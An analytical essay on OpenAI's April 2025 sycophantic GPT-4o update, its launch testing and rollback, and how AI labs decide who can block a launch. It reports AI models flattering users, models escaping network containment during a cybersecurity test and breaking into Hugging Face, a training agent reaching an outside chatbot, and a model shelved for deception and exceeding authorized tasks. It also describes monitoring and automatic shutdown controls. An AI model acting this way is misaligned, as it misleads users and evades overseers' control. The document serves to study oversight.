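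The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published how it weighted the signals or explained what the primary one measures.

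Suppose, for example, that someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.62. If approval has 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.68 to about 0.67. The two answers tie at about 43%, so a small change in weight around that point can switch training from pushing the model towards candour to pushing it towards flattery.

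Changes that are harmless separately can therefore be harmful together. If three engineers each add 15 percentage points to a weight on approval that starts at zero, each will find that the model is still candid in their own test, and only the combined update will flatter people. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. Its engineers test many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the April changes, including those involving ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial on its own.

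The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on these ratings for the first time after collecting them for years. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI described the ratings as a normal part of training and admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". So the change may have been in how the ratings entered the score, or how much they counted.

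### What each launch test could stop

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of test.

| Test | What it examined | Could a failure block the launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared datasets covering maths, coding, chat and personality | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk to it | No, they only informed the decision | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
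| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Good enough to go on to a user trial |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | No, they only informed the decision | Users seemed to like it |

The evaluations that could block a launch were mainly meant to stop bad actors from getting dangerous help, but sycophancy mostly harms well-meaning users who take the praise seriously. OpenAI was also working on tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

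OpenAI's launch process did not test for sycophancy, so an update could break the Model Spec's rule against it without failing any test. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but neither the discussions nor the research had become part of the launch review.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because OpenAI had already trained the model partly on user approval. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to get them in a trial too, whether by helping people or by flattering them. The trial could show that the training had worked, but not whether users approved of the help or the flattery. Usage is a little more independent of the ratings, though people may also come back for the flattery.

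Flattery is common, so detecting an increase in it takes a smaller sample than the rare stalking cases in the earlier example required. If the share of flattering answers rose from 5% to 10%, a reviewer who read about 430 random answers from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI could have done this with a tiny fraction of its trial data, but someone first had to decide what counted as flattery.

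### The release and the rollback

OpenAI says the ChatGPT update had good test results, so the company had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which it could do quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update reached a very large number of people within days.

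Users liked the model in the trial but complained as soon as everyone had it. One likely reason is that a rating covers a single answer. A compliment that is pleasant the first time can be tiresome by the tenth, and it means less once people compare notes online and find that ChatGPT praises everyone just as highly. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

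### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They add detail to OpenAI's account that users "liked" the model. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

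Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had started measuring usage regularly in early 2023, which he said was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

A different team, Model Behavior, ran the vibe check and was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One of its members told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised the user too much. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

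This differs from OpenAI's account, in which testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if people raised the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a finding of the review. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, and some of that detail didn't reach the people who made the decision.

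The article includes no denial from OpenAI of the A/B results or the Slack discussion, but the company rejects the idea that it pursues usage at users' expense and describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Spokeswoman Hannah Wong said OpenAI pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

That is often true, but OpenAI had some evidence to the contrary. Its safety staff and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company with these findings can't assume that a higher return rate is good news.

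The findings appeared in March 2025, a month before the HH update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break during very long sessions but weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous. The idea stalled for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

The clearest growth target in the article dates from October 2025. That month, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence of pressure on the product team that autumn, but it doesn't show that the same target existed in April or that anyone's bonus depended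 on HH.

The case is good evidence that a precise figure can outweigh an imprecise warning, even when a separate team gives the warning openly. Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The case isn't clear evidence of measurement capture, because neither account shows that one team formally owned both measures. The product team watched the return rate and Model Behavior judged the tone, though OpenAI hasn't published the reporting lines or said who had the final vote. Nobody seems to have redefined a harm number to make it look smaller, either, because there was none.

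### How much weight a vague warning deserves

OpenAI's decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight. Experienced testers often find something odd about a new model, and a company that held back a release each time would release very little. OpenAI had also made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, too few for it to know how often its testers' doubts were justified.

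But warnings that are usually wrong can still justify a delay. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will be uneasy about 9 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so one in four of the updates that worry them is faulty. Waiting then makes sense if a bad release does more than three times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. That seems likely for a product with 500 million weekly users, particularly if staff use the delay to investigate the testers' concern.

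The good A/B result should have changed this estimate very little, because users would probably approve of a flattering model at least as much as a helpful one. If the testers had complained that the model was unpleasant to use, the result would have been good evidence against that complaint.

OpenAI could also measure how reliable its testers' judgement is. Before each launch, each tester could record how likely they think a serious problem is, say 20%, and what kind of problem they expect. After a few dozen launches, the company could compare these forecasts with what happened. The forecasts would still be subjective, but reviewers would have a number to consider alongside the A/B test results.

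### The promise to block launches

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. Where it had no exact measure, it would rely on proxies or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

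This addresses what went wrong in April and goes further than Facebook's guardrails, which protected engagement from safety changes. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who can overrule them, so a head of product who wanted to launch could still decide that a tester's doubts weren't a blocking concern.

Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because they rarely hear about models it holds back. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it cited poor results in alignment tests, so that decision doesn't show whether testers' unease alone can hold back a model.

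The volunteer phase may reveal things the A/B test doesn't, because volunteers can explain what annoys them instead of only giving a thumbs-up. But they are also likely to be enthusiasts, and people who are becoming dependent on ChatGPT may be the least likely to report a problem with it.

### How OpenAI has tested later models

OpenAI kept its specific promise about sycophancy tests when it released its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that August, gives scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

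The results from real traffic are the more useful of the two because OpenAI took a random sample of answers instead of asking users whether they liked them. But the card gives only the relative fall. A 69% drop could be from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This correction was reasonable, but it brings back a form of the April problem. If the same software scored answers in both training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever that software classifies as flattery. A model that stops calling people geniuses but still never tells them they are wrong could score well on those tests. Human reviewers who had no part in the training could check for this.

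In the same card, OpenAI called emotional dependency hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare. It later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. But because the rate is so low, an A/B test would need over a million users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in it, so it makes sense to test the model's answers directly instead of waiting for users to become dependent.

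OpenAI soon began doing this. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* named emotional reliance as one of three areas the company was working to improve. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, according to a passage quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the new test, which checks whether a model breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

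By the following summer OpenAI was testing whole conversations with simulated users who try to draw the model into bad behaviour. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show the share of the model's messages that followed the rules on emotional reliance:

| Model | Messages that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
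| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

The failure rate rose from 1.5% with GPT-5.4 to 8.5% with GPT-5.5. If OpenAI required each new model to do at least as well as the last, GPT-5.5 would have failed. But these scores don't establish that the company saw the decline and launched anyway. It builds the tests from cases that its existing models handle badly, which can make a recent model look worse than it would have looked at its own launch. OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. It gives no pass mark with the scores, so readers can't tell what score would stop a release.

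The GPT-5.6 card describes a method that would have been useful in April 2025, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, though the card has no section on sycophancy. Staff take past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, have the new model write a new final reply, and use software to label the results. With a label for flattery, they could have compared HH with its predecessor before any user saw HH. Because the method replaces only one reply, it can't show how someone's beliefs or habits would change over weeks of talking to the new model.

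OpenAI has since broadened its tests beyond emergencies. In September 2026 it released a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). These ordinary conversations matter for sycophancy because a user describing a quarrel may want agreement more than good advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published the following month, includes a section on the benchmark.

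Transluce, an outside research group that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

OpenAI's own results on teenage safety are more favorable than those of an outside assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts. The institute's testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than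 a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The safeguard against explicit sexual role-play worked in the tests.

Both can be right, because OpenAI's card compares one model's answers with another's, while a parent relies on the whole product, including the alerts. A model can give better answers while the alert system fails, and a launch review based only on the model's scores would miss that failure.

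### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

Some sycophancy remained after OpenAI removed HH and went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5 replaced GG as the default in August 2025.

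Some users then complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting people choose a friendlier personality. The complaints were sincere, and adults may reasonably want a warm chatbot. Approval is still a poor guide to this harm, because people who have become attached to a flattering model will object most when it changes.

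OpenAI later told developers that they would lose access to its chatgpt-4o-latest model on February 16, 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. A spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the developer service, not to ChatGPT.

By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death that August. Seven other parties sued in November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence, and the cases were still under way in December, according to PolitiFact. After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

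The April update can explain only a small part of these cases. HH was available for a few days, and Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and reported that the problems continued through the spring and summer. OpenAI noticed the flattery in HH within a weekend because it was blatant and users publicly mocked it. The milder flattery in GG drew less ridicule and stayed in the default model for months.

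## Who can stop a model launch at an AI lab

After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when users liked the model. How much that promise matters depends on who makes the final decision. OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised nine days before it began releasing the update.

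### OpenAI's written rules

When OpenAI plans to release a model that might have dangerous new abilities, staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. SAG judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper study, such as trials in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against them and the risk that remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or find the safeguards inadequate.

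The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the framework doesn't stop the chief executive from replacing one who objects often. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without SAG, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". In the earlier formula, growth minus λ times harm, SAG estimates the harm and the chief executive chooses λ.

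Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a launch beforehand, so its members have to learn of a problem and act on it in time. If they act after the release, people may already have misused the model.

There is a reasonable case for giving the chief executive the final say. A committee that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products may block too much, while a chief executive has to answer for both. But a chief executive also has to raise money, and new models help with that. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a second-hand account of reporting by The Information, Altman told staff in the spring of 2026 that he would stop directly overseeing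 safety and security and focus on capital, supply chains and data centres.

More people can see the evidence than can act on it. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. Employees may also report a suspected breach of the rules.

### Which risks count

The *Preparedness Framework* covers only harms as large as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A new risk has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it in the same way, one of which is that the company can measure it.

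It makes sense for a rule that stops launches to rely on written tests, because a model can't fail a test that doesn't exist. But this means the strictest part of OpenAI's launch review leaves out vague warnings like the one testers gave in April 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and flattery would not fit either. OpenAI handles such problems through its ordinary rules on model behaviour.

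Even for the tracked risks, SAG makes a "holistic" judgement that considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores. It can therefore treat a model as dangerous when the scores look fine, but it can also explain away a bad score.

OpenAI may also lower its own safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to say so publicly, show that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least protective company in the industry, but it would still let OpenAI lower its safeguards gradually as that company lowers its own.

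In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. It lowers the threshold for harm to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers two more risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to look for it after release, so manipulation risk is still unlikely to block a launch.

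The new document barely changes who decides on launches. It refers readers to the appendix of the older framework for the details of those decisions, and OpenAI (2026) said that framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document mainly adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes, and that the company must publish its reasons for any material change to the document within 30 days. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. That record could help a board member challenge a launch, because it commits the people who approved the launch to a prediction.

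One rule in the older framework seems to leave the chief executive little discretion. If a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach that level, for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold forced OpenAI to require stronger safeguards for Astra's release, but the company also writes the standard for ending such a halt and judges whether it has met that standard.

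### The July 2026 reorganization

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had led OpenAI's safety systems group since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, whose role now covered both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), summarizing a Wired report. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint. There were therefore two levels of research management between the head of safety and the chief executive.

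Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" (Gizmodo, *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*). He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026, with at least four numbered models in between, or roughly one release every two months. If a review just before launch found a fault that took four weeks of retraining to fix, the repair would take up nearly half of a two-month release cycle, compared with 15% of a six-month one. The same fault might take only a few days to fix if it were caught early in training.

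Critics of the change argue that a safety team inside the research division is less independent than one with a separate reporting line, and so less able to delay or block a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports this objection alongside Chen's case. Like the general case for integration, Chen's reasons apply mainly to preventing harm, not to judging whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI could have moved the people who make models safer into research and had the people who judge the models' safety report to the board committee.

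Nick Turley's product team, not Chen's division, tracked the growth metric, which was how often people returned to ChatGPT. Moving safety into research therefore didn't put it under the team that tracked growth. But a research division wants its models released, and a review that holds one back delays the division's own work. OpenAI hasn't published how it sets the pay or goals of Chen, Glaese or Jain, and that information would show more about their incentives than their titles do.

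The July reorganization also changed less than it seemed to. If Intelligibberish's account is right, safety already reported to Chen by April, and the reorganization mainly placed Glaese between Chen and the head of safety. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

Turnover may have mattered as much as structure, because a new head of safety can have the same formal authority as the last one and still not know which executives will support a delay. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports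 that in the summer of 2026 the company also lost Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, who had been its head of ethics for less than a year.

### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designing ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI reportedly described this as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

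"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement and hadn't withdrawn its story.

The two accounts mostly agree on who does the work but disagree on whether several subject leaders with a common boss still count as a team. A clearer answer would have said whether anyone below Jain was still responsible for all the subjects together. OpenAI had hired a Head of Preparedness earlier in the year, who was still in the job when Heidecke left, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists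 that job among those whose holders can propose changes to the framework, but the spokesperson's statement didn't mention the job.

Risks add up across subjects, so someone has to calculate the combined risk and decide whether it is acceptable, even if each risk is acceptable on its own. Suppose the leaders for three subjects each report a 2% chance of a severe failure and consider that acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe failure is 1 − 0.98³, or almost 6%.

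Some risks also span more than one subject. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model that is good at cyberattacks and can act alone for long periods might disable OpenAI's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. Something similar had happened in early July, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cyber specialist would understand the break-in best, but its lesson applied to the containment of every model.

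SAG and Jain still cover all the subjects, so OpenAI has people who can consider them together. But SAG depends on reports that others write, and Jain also runs the safety organization. A small team with no other duties is more likely to notice a danger that no single report covers.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence against the critics is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, two months after the reorganization. It had planned to release the model in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do, according to the Reuters summary *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

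A head of safety inside the research division gave the public explanation for a cancelled flagship launch, which shows that such cancellations are possible under that reporting line. The case is weaker evidence on whether the reporting line makes them rarer, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows who made this decision. Under the written rules, it belonged to the chief executive or a designee, who may have followed Jain's advice, reached the same view independently or had commercial reasons as well.

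Those commercial reasons were probably strong. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, particularly for businesses that give it access to their files. A growth team and a safety team would often recommend the same response to this kind of fault. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, so another incident would have been very damaging.

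Suppose that a company whose safety team has real power would have stopped this launch 90% of the time, and that a company whose safety team has none would still have stopped it 50% of the time, for the reasons above. Someone who began with even odds on which kind of company OpenAI was should now think it 64% likely that its safety team has real power (0.9 / 1.4), a noticeable shift but far from settling the question. A harder test of the team's power would be a model that customers loved and whose danger they would never notice, such as one that gave too much help to someone trying to make biological weapons.

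The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The faster release cycle that worried Chen may also make it easier to cancel a launch, since a company that expects another model in two months loses less by dropping the current one.

### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, had resigned by early October. According to the trade site Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken" and faulted OpenAI for moving from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

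Robinson was well placed to judge, because his team had to describe the evidence for each launch. His criticism is also compatible with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company can stop a model that fails a test and still leave its staff no time between launches to add missing tests, such as the sycophancy test that was missing in April 2025. With a new model every two months, this work is easy to keep putting off until after the next release. However, Robinson is one former employee, and people who resign over a problem tend to see it as worse than those who stay.

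That same month OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had helped lead work on written safety arguments, and Balesni had tested models for alignment. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

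The three gave their side in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, SAG and a third advisory body (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, at a time when OpenAI was still writing its policies on such contacts. Wang acknowledges opening a sensitive email meant for an executive. She says this was an accident, which happened because the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she told the executive within minutes.

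Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. The more important claim in Korbak and colleagues' letter is that the remaining employees now fear raising concerns, because conduct that seemed normal a month earlier had apparently become grounds for dismissal. The *Preparedness Framework* relies on employees to report breaches, and they will do so only if they know what is allowed. Without reversing the dismissals, OpenAI could address that by publishing clear rules on contact with outside safety organizations, which is one of the letter's requests.

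### Reviews before staff use and before release

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. The table is based on a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

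| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for real work | The model's alignment, software that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and the public | The model's alignment, the same kind of software, investigation of misuse |

The review before staff use fills a gap in the 2025 framework, which covered some agents that only staff would use, but mainly those that were a large advance on earlier systems. A model in staff use can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, so a badly behaved one could damage the company long before any customer sees it. Before giving a model to staff, OpenAI now tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past work in the company's coding tool.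 It tests further before a public release, and brings in outside testers for the most capable models.

Objections are also easier to act on at this stage, because a failure delays only internal work. There is still pressure to approve, because OpenAI's researchers want to use the newest model to help build the next one.

The new process defines testing more clearly than authority. SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, but neither has to agree before a model moves to the next stage. The chief executive therefore appears to keep the final say, as under the older framework.

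Neither review would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The main model involved was a research system that OpenAI never planned to release, so a launch review would not have examined it. For the research stage, OpenAI relies on containment, training its frontier models without an internet connection. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

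An incident on September 20 shows why it should be clear who has the power to stop something. An agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI has since built a control system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September came from people working out what to do, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. The more useful change is that the system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Like a blocking evaluation, this stop takes effect without anyone having to argue for it.

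### How much outside pressure contributed

OpenAI says it tightened its requirements for training, testing and release because of the Hugging Face break-in. It paused some training for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned training run. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. These pauses were expensive. OpenAI had published no such reviews for staff use before July, though the written rules on who decides were already the same.

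The break-in also drew outside attention. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four groups that joined in November, but they got considerably less access than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general had begun investigating its advertising, user data and internal policies. The US government had approved GPT-5.6 before its release.

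Staff applied some of the pressure. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A company can't easily ignore that many employees when it competes for a small number of researchers.

These influences can't be separated from OpenAI's own judgement, and not all of them favor caution. A company about to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal but also to show investors a strong new model. The order of events suggests that the break-in mattered more than the July reorganization. If so, the new reviews will be tested most after a quiet year, when fewer outsiders are watching and a delay is harder to justify.

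### Sign-off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's two main American competitors have also published rules for dangerous models. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the versions in force that year.

Under that year's policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Employees could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and could take complaints about the officer to a board member.

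Google DeepMind's policy required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve a response plan when a test result reached an alert threshold. Its examples included the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but it did not specify which body would decide a particular case.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
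| Who signs off | Chief executive or a designee, after SAG's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can challenge the decision | The board can reverse it | The board and the Trust hear of it before release | The approval rule names no further step |
| Who sees the evidence | SAG, the board committee and, in summary, staff who ask | The two decision-makers, the board and the Trust | The councils that review the plan |

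Anthropic's requirement to inform the board before release is stronger than OpenAI's, because directors can't intervene in a launch they haven't heard about. Anthropic's second signature helps only if the officer who signs is willing to disagree with the chief executive who employs them. DeepMind's councils spread the decision among several people, so no executive can overrule an adviser alone, but because the policy doesn't say who makes the decision, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

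None of the three companies gave an outsider a vote, and all three can rewrite their rules. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Requiring the right people to sign off offers less protection if the company no longer has to stop when they find a problem.

### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Public disputes tend to involve senior people and famous models, but two interview studies describe the same problem among ordinary staff whose job is to make AI products fair, safe or accountable. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations.

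Ali and colleagues found that product launches dominated ethics workers' jobs. A product team with a release date has little reason to welcome someone who raises a new problem, and the ethics worker often has no authority to insist. Robinson made a similar complaint, though he had much more influence than these workers.

Their interviewees also struggled to quantify their work, at companies that used metrics to set goals and reward people. Someone who persuades a team to drop a harmful feature can't show the harm this prevented, so an engineer who raised daily use has an easier case for promotion.

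Frequent reorganizations were another obstacle. People without formal power depend on knowing whom to ask and who will listen, and they lose much of that knowledge whenever the company moves teams around. OpenAI's successive changes to its safety teams probably caused a similar loss, which no organization chart would show, even where every researcher kept a job and every subject still had someone responsible for it.

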